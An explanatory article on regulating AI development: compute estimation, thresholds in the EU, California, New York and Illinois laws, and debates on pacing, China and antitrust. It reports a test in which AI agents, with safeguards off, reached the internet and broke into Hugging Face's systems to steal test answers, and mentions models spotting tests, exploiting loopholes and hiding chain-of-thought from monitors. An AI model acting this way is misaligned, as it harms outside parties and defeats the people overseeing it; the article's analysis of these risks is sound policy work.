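# Regulating the compute and methods used to train advanced AI

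## What goes into training an AI model and what rules can target

Regulation of AI development applies while a company is still making an AI model. Governments can also act later, when the company releases the model or someone uses it to do harm. Rules on development might limit the computing power used in a training run, forbid a training method, ban the creation of models with certain abilities, or require companies to report large training runs. The main laws so far, from the European Union, California and New York, put duties on the developers of the largest models but set no upper limit. Proposals go further. One in California would let the state cap the computing power that companies use for AI research done by AI systems, and a bill before the US Congress would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything.

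### How developers make a model

A model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed pattern of calculations, and parameters, which are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Training runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), housed by the thousand in data centres. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a power supply of 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI owns very little of that hardware. It rents from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, so a regulator can ask those companies, as well as the developer, how much computing was done.

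Developers also need data. They collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and harmful material, and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on its open model of the same name, describes the training data in unusual detail. The model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Web pages, including synthetic text based on them, made up about 49% of the data in the first phase and 38% in the second. The rest included code, mathematics, Wikipedia and legal texts. Nvidia used Qwen3, another developer's model, to write part of the legal material, so even a well-documented dataset can contain text generated by other models.

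In pre-training, the model predicts this material piece by piece, and the software adjusts the parameters after each batch so that later predictions are slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by many governments. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

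In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards good attempts. Developers can also apply these two steps separately to several specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then merging them into a single model by distillation.

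Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger one. It can take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. A company can also distill another company's model, with or without its permission. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

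Developers also test models throughout this process. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic took snapshots during training, tested a version without safeguards, and gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations. Early signs of its strength worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic released the model in April, but only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, so it had been in use inside the company for more than a month before any customer had it.

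A developer usually releases a model either by publishing its parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model) or by keeping them and letting customers send requests over the internet. Running the finished model is called inference, and it uses a great deal of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that inference made up roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, with research and training making up the other half. Reasoning models use even more computing for inference because they write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

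### Counting compute

Compute is the computing power used in all these stages, and two of its units are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Laws that measure the size of a training run use the total number of operations, in FLOP.

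The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept the two common ways to estimate that total. One, for developers with good hardware records, is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. For an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s at half of peak speed, this gives about 10²³ FLOP.

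The other estimate needs only two facts about the model:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes two operations, because the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how to reduce the error, takes four, because it needs two calculations that are each as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the values entering the layer, so that the correction can reach earlier layers, and the other finds how the error depends on the parameter itself. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, sets out the algebra for a single layer. *Language Models are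 Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used the same count.

The formula leaves out some smaller terms, including part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared the formula with a fuller count for three of Meta's Llama 2 models and found that the fuller count was 12 to 20% higher.

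The word "active" matters more than that error. Many recent models are mixtures of experts: they contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the calculation, instead of only the active ones, would give a figure about 33 times too high. The correct figure is 3% below 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. That gap means little, because the Commission tolerates an error of 30% in developers' estimates and the calculation covers only pre-training. The same calculation gives 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 55 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens.

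Reinforcement learning requires a different compute calculation because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 operations per active parameter to generate each token, 2 for a reference copy of the model to score it, and the usual 6 for training, for a total of about 10. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out of legal compute counts, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. That argument is weaker now because developers use more compute to train models to reason.

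Compute also does not directly measure a model's capability. Better architectures, data and training methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. As efficiency rises, a fixed limit in FLOP gradually allows more capable models.

A developer also uses much more compute than goes into the final training run, which produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide error bars, and measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less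 efficiently, so the final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher. Even so, a rule that covers only the final run would miss a large part, and perhaps most, of a developer's computing.

### What a rule can attach to

Rules on AI differ first in what a regulator must examine to decide whether they apply. The table gives one example of each kind.

| The rule attaches to | Example | Status in December 2026 |
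|---|---|---|
| An amount of compute | EU duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| A use of compute | A cap in California on compute for AI research that AI systems carry out | Proposed |
| A technique | A ban on penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought | Hypothetical |
| A data source | The EU duty to respect copyright holders' opt-outs when gathering training data | In force |
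| A capability | The US bill to ban superintelligence | Before Congress |
| A harmful use | The EU ban on social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment | In force |

The rationale for the technique example would be that people monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and if a developer penalises bad thoughts during training, the model may learn to hide them.

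Regulators can assess these targets at different times. A developer has to plan its compute before training starts, so a regulator can have an estimate before the model exists, but nobody can test capabilities until there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler prefer compute as an early filter largely for this reason, though they concede that it is only a crude proxy for risk. Evidence of techniques and data sources is mainly in a company's code and records, so a regulator needs access to those or has to rely on what the company says.

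Actual laws mix the categories. The EU targets models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It uses compute, which is easy to measure, only to presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. A developer can argue that its model lacks them despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model that used less.

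Rules also differ in what they require once they apply. Some impose duties but let the developer go ahead. Under the EU Act, a developer whose model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, and must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Stricter rules require permission first. US export controls on advanced AI chips, for example, require a seller to get a licence before shipping controlled chips to China. The strictest rules forbid an activity altogether, as the superintelligence bill would.

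A law could draw a line at 10²⁶ FLOP and require developers above it to report, wait for a licence, or stop. The line is a compute threshold if it only triggers reporting and training above it stays legal, and a compute ceiling if training above it is banned. If a harmless model exceeds the line, a reporting duty wastes some staff time, whereas a ceiling prevents the model from existing. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to determine which models get a closer look, but generally not which safety measures developers must ultimately take.

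### Development, use and the case in between

Some rules clearly regulate either development or use. A compute ceiling regulates development, because a company would break it as soon as its training run passed the limit, even if nobody ever ran the model. The ban on social scoring regulates use. It applies to a bank or a city government regardless of how the model was made, and a model capable of scoring people stays legal as long as nobody uses it for that.

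A model that only its own developer uses is harder to classify as in development or in use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Such a system resembles one in use because it is doing work, but it has no customers. It may also have fewer safeguards than a public version and more access, including the power to change code and launch training runs. If it does AI research, using it is also a way of developing the next model.

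Legislators have handled internal use differently. Kwon and Casper find that the California and New York laws address it explicitly but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only once a system goes outside the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU's law covers internal use. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that helps run a company's customer service would probably meet that test, but it is much less clear whether a model that only helps design its successor would.

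The compute count has the same problem. The Commission tells developers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they discard, so when one model writes training data for its successor, that compute counts toward the successor's total. The count excludes exploratory research that improves the new model only through lessons that humans learn. When AI agents run the experiments and draw the lessons themselves, that exclusion no longer clearly applies.

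## Arguments for and against regulating development

The case for regulating AI while a developer is still making it rests on five premises:

1. An AI model can do serious harm before its developer releases it.
2. Testing models and regulating their use would leave too much of the danger in place.
3. Governments can control compute.
4. Restraint in one country lowers the total risk, even if other countries do not follow.
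5. The benefits of restraint outweigh its costs.

The case for a compute ceiling depends on all five premises, but people can support milder rules without accepting all of them. For example, a requirement to report large training runs barely slows a developer, so someone who worries that China would overtake a slower United States can still support it.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it. A few days later, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asks the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools for pacing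 automated AI development, but does not ask for a slowdown now. The blogger Zvi praises that restraint in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, though he would have said more about the risk to human survival.

The signatories acknowledge that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. If the comparison is right, good intentions inside the companies won't be enough, and someone has to impose limits on all of them at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

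On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test in July. He wants developers to keep training models but to take enough time to make them safe, and to have outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

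Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could examine training processes as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

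The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that several competitors agreed with him. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. But they did not all want the same thing from government. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but saw no reason to wait for legislation before starting. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors and warned against leaving control of AI to a handful of companies.

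President Trump rejected an AI slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he called the companies' concerns "a hoax" during a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, who also considers the risks overblown. Yet on 29 September Trump, Huang and the leaders of five AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by independent board members. These commitments are voluntary, though the accord states that it may make sense to turn them into law "over time". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on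 AI, treated the matter as largely settled.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a possible federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and resident evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still describes stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

### Harm before release

The attack that alarmed Amodei is the best evidence that a model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it did not intend to release. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models reached the public internet from 8 July. They found login credentials that other people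 had left exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to solve the test and had inferred that the company might hold the solutions. The unreleased prototype was responsible for much of the activity.

OpenAI was slow to notice. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

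Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objects that much of what Amodei proposes has been binding in the EU since August 2025, including adversarial testing, protection against cyberattacks and the reporting of serious incidents. But those duties largely apply to models that a company places on the market. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a market launch, so an accident during a test may fall outside it. The Act may therefore not cover the prototype, which OpenAI was never going to sell.

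The incident can also be read more modestly, as one company's failure to secure a test properly, for which the remedy is better security. Amodei himself grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The test conditions differed from those that customers encounter, and OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

But these unusual conditions are normal during development. Developers have to test a model without safeguards to learn what it can do, so the most capable models regularly run with the least protection. Amodei also says that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds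 of billions of dollars in damage. That period begins in March 2027, so it is too early to check his forecast against events.

The incident therefore shows that harm before release is possible, but not that it will be catastrophic. Stronger containment would have stopped these agents even if OpenAI had trained the same models, so the incident supports rules on containment and incident reporting much more directly than limits on training compute.

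### The limits of testing and of rules on use

A government might accept all this and still prefer to test each model before release and punish people who misuse it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to doubt that testing is reliable enough. Test results often fail to predict how a model behaves in the world. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. The Hugging Face attack was an extreme case of exploiting a loophole. If an agent steals the solution, its score no longer measures the intended skill. Testing a finished model also comes too late to prevent harm during training or the test itself.

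Rules on how AI is used work only if the authorities can find the user. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall it. A ban on using AI to build biological weapons does little to deter someone who already intends to break the law against building them.

Many people think regulation should target the use of AI rather than its development. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed a California bill on frontier models in 2024, compared AI with an electric motor, which can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor is neither safe nor unsafe, and its maker cannot foresee everything people will build with it. Regulators of medicine, banking or aviation already know what can go wrong in their field and can judge an AI product there by its results. Sacks makes a related argument about liability. The Straits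 Times reported that he told AI companies they already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that they are free to slow down without anyone's permission. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has taken a similar approach under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), it pursues companies that make false claims about their AI and no longer targets products merely because someone could use them illegally.

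Regulating the uses of AI through sector law and liability seems right for most of the harm that AI does. A bank that uses a model to discriminate against borrowers, or a clinic that relies on a model's bad medical advice, has a regulator and identifiable victims. Liability works less well when the damage is larger than the company could ever pay, when investigators can't trace it to a particular model, or when no one is left in a position to sue. Some AI systems may also fall outside any regulated sector. Huijts points out that the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms and search engines to assess certain risks, has limited reach when a model is used internally and not as part of the platform's service. No sector regulator was responsible for OpenAI's test environment either.

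So the second premise is convincing for a narrow class of harms, those that are very large, very fast or hard to trace. Amodei's proposal for resident evaluators is partly a response to that premise. He takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would see how a company trains and handles its models, which a test of the final product cannot show, but someone would still need the power to act on what they find.

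### Whether governments can control compute

Apart from compute, an AI developer's main inputs are hard to police. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to police.

Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. OpenAI's supply of 1.9 gigawatts is about what two large nuclear reactors produce. Compute is also excludable, meaning that someone can keep others from having it, because chips are physical objects and two companies cannot both hold the same one. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and know how fast each one runs. Very few companies can supply it. When the paper appeared, Nvidia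 designed most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them.

According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties let governments see who is training large models, steer compute towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules by cutting off developers that break them. The tools for doing so, from audits to features built into chips, raise their own problems.

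A regulator that controls compute does not necessarily control AI, though. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so a given ability needs less compute each year, and distillation lets a weaker developer copy some of the abilities a stronger one paid to develop. In August 2026 Ferguson observed that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that some dangerous models may need little compute. There is not yet enough evidence to say how well training compute predicts danger.

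Defenders of regulation can reply that rules on the few companies with the most compute would be useful even if they did not control every model forever. New abilities usually appear first in those companies' models and later in cheaper copies, so the rules would give everyone else time to prepare for what the copies will be able to do. This is a good argument for delaying new abilities, but it gives little support to the idea that regulation could prevent them permanently.

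The concentrated supply of chips also poses a risk to competition. Ferguson considers competition between model developers healthy and sees the greater risk in chips, energy and construction, where existing monopolies could squeeze the developers who depend on them. A government that relies on a few suppliers to enforce its rules has a reason to keep their number small, which conflicts with the aims of competition policy.

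### The race with China

The most common objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China would not slow down. Trump summarized it during a trip to Ireland on 13 September as "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he accepted the need for some regulation, without giving specifics, but worried about losing the American lead and thought winning would help to deal with the risks. When he signed the accord two weeks later, he said the race would probably have no second place.

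If the stakes are as high as claimed, a slowdown in one country only changes which country builds the most dangerous systems first. A slowdown in the United States might even raise the total risk, since American officials would have less influence over how Chinese companies build these systems.

One reply is that many rules burden companies too little to affect the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes this case for the California and New York laws, which require, among other things, that the largest companies disclose the document describing how their models should behave. An American lead depends much more on keeping the advantage in compute and protecting technical secrets. The argument is persuasive for disclosure rules, but it does not apply to rules meant to slow development.

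In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios, argue that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation and may steal algorithms or the models themselves, so if American models were less capable, there would be less to copy or steal. One example of distillation is MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges with Claude.

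How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from American models. Suppose that the United States is *L* months ahead and stops improving its models for *T* months, and that a share *s* of Chinese progress depends on new American models. Then:

**new lead = L − (1 − s) × T**

If the United States has a lead of 8 months and halts for 12, it stays 2 months ahead when *s* is one half, but China ends up 1 month ahead when *s* is one quarter. The break-even point is one third. The numbers are invented and the model is crude, but it shows that the argument of Lifland and colleagues can be correct and the United States can still lose its lead. The real value of *s* is hard to measure because companies that distil without permission have good reason to hide it.

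Amodei tries to avoid the problem by combining the slowdown with measures to hold China back. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models better against theft and act against unauthorised distillation. These measures could lengthen the American lead before any slowdown begins. They also overlap with the AI Futures Project's argument, so adding the two together would count the same benefit twice. If American companies manage to stop distillation and theft, China will already have lost that help, and slowing American development would not reduce it further.

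Others deny that keeping a lead over China is what matters most. *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay, argues that if the West races to build highly capable AI, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. If the main danger is losing control of an AI system, how carefully it is built matters more than which country builds it. Someone who mainly fears Chinese military dominance will draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

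Many supporters of a slower pace hope for an agreement that binds both the United States and China. Lifland and colleagues favour starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is pessimistic about domestic regulation and even more so about international restraint, but argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made efforts on this scale before. In 2026, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's development and exclude it from AI governance, the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In the same month, however, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit training, but the contact it requires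 could help the two countries reach an agreement later.

### What restraint would cost

The most obvious drawback of regulating AI development is that it could delay the benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a one-year slowdown delayed such cures by a year, many people who might have lived would die. Amodei still argues for pacing development, accepting this harm in return for a lower chance of disaster.

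Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that changes in people and organisations, more than the capability of the models, will determine how quickly AI affects society. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials. If they are right, regulation that delayed model capability by a year would delay the benefits by less than a year. The same reasoning suggests that many harms will also arrive slowly, which weakens the case for regulating quickly. But it applies less to harms such as cyberattacks, which can happen without a hospital or ministry changing its procedures.

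The three researchers draw a different policy conclusion from this. They say the most neglected defence against AI risks is societal resilience, the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand harm from any cause. Better defences work against Chinese models, stolen models and models that regulation misses. The Hugging Face incident offers some support for this view, because OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intruder itself. But Hugging Face did so only after agents had broken into its production systems, and stronger defences for victims do not remove the reasons for better containment at the source. Resilience competes with restraint for money and attention, but a government can pursue both.

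#### Capture and the concentration of power

Critics from opposite political camps suspect the companies' motives. Sacks directly accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Ferguson, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, told an audience in September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who does not want a small group of companies with shared commercial interests to write the rules.

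Anthropic had a commercial motive to call for a slower AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was ahead when its chief executive made the call, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but he opposes letting the industry police itself. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, took the same view of the White House accord, calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and urging Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Suspicion of the companies is an argument about who should write the rules, and it leads Sacks to favour fewer rules and Karpf and Khan to favour rules written by government.

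Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on its design. An expensive licence that every developer needs would favour companies with large legal teams. Duties that apply only above a high level of compute would spare small companies until they grow. A compute ceiling would hold back the leaders first and let others catch up, so a leader that cared only about market share would have little reason to support one. A limit on each company's rate of improvement deserves the most suspicion of these rules, because it could preserve the companies' current ranking.

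Regulation could also concentrate power in the state. A government that can decide who trains a large model, and when, might favour its friends or punish its critics. Lifland and colleagues prefer a system in which outside experts would assess each company's risk, but they acknowledge that because such judgements are subjective, the system is less robust against a malicious or incompetent government. However, power could also become concentrated without regulation. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead could grow into a very large one, leaving an unelected company far ahead of the others.

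Anyone can run open-weight models, which limits a company's power but also limits what regulators can do after a model is released. Willison describes a rival open letter from July that defended these models as part of a long tradition of building on earlier technology. Anthropic did not sign it. The company said it had never advocated a ban on such models, but it warned of their use in cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for action against large-scale distillation.

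#### Antitrust

Competition law makes it risky for companies to solve the prisoner's dilemma on their own. Competitors cannot simply agree to produce less or innovate more slowly, even for a good reason. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Huijts writes that in Europe an agreement on the pace of development could violate Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, particularly if it restricted innovation or disadvantaged new competitors. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful.

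OpenAI doubts an antitrust waiver is necessary. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Antitrust experts also told reporters that existing legal doctrines allow companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks, and several pointed to an earlier statement by US authorities that permits companies to share cybersecurity information.

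Sharing test results or security warnings is probably legal for AI companies. Coordinated pacing would require them to agree not to train a stronger model before a certain date, which is much closer to what the law forbids. Yet in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, and described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

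A statute that set the same limit for every developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other. Sacks's alternative, in which each company slows down when it sees fit, also avoids it. There is some evidence that companies will do this. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, and in September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. It is less clear whether a company would hold back for a year while its competitors carried on.

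### Facts and values in the argument

The Hugging Face incident has partly answered the empirical question of whether models can do serious harm before release, but how serious that harm could become is still a forecast. Whether compute can be governed is also an empirical question, and inspectors could learn more about it by attempting inspections. Evidence can show how often tests miss dangerous abilities and how well liability deters careless companies, but deciding how much remaining danger is too much requires a value judgement.

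The premise about restraint in one country mixes facts and value judgments the most. The size of the American lead and China's dependence on American models are facts, even if nobody knows them precisely. But "total risk" combines the risk of losing control of AI with the risk of a world dominated by an authoritarian government, and people weigh these very differently.

The last premise is mainly a value judgement. Better data could narrow the estimates of delayed cures or lost competition, but could not settle how many early deaths a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe would justify, or whether it is worse for a few companies to hold great power than for a government to do so.

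## Compute thresholds in current law

Four laws now make a developer's duties depend on how much compute it uses in training: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The EU and California laws are in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All four allow training runs that exceed a set number of operations, but a developer that carries out or plans such a run takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents.

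The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the three states' is 10²⁶. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, would reach the EU threshold in a little over two days and the states' threshold in about 23 days.

| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Main duties | Maximum fine | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer puts the model on the EU market, or plans to | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
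| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents within 15 days, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same revenue test | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
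| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same revenue test | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

### The EU's presumption

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The European Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech meets both criteria, but it is not general-purpose if it only does transcription well.

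The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is in the Act itself and triggers the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. A developer must estimate a model's total compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission, report the estimate to two significant digits and explain how it was calculated. If it is below, the developer must keep track of compute for as long as it works on the model, because later training can push the total over the threshold. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to notify it, and can classify the model without the developer's help.

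A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of proving that its model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or forecasts and details such as the model's architecture and training data. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have already dealt with the risk. If it accepts the developer's other arguments, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

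The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, and it considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been close to the frontier in 2023 but would be well behind it in late 2026, so its developer would now have a better case for rebuttal.

The Commission can designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting. A developer must wait at least six months after designation to ask for a reassessment. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ threshold or add benchmarks alongside compute by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require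 reopening the whole Act.

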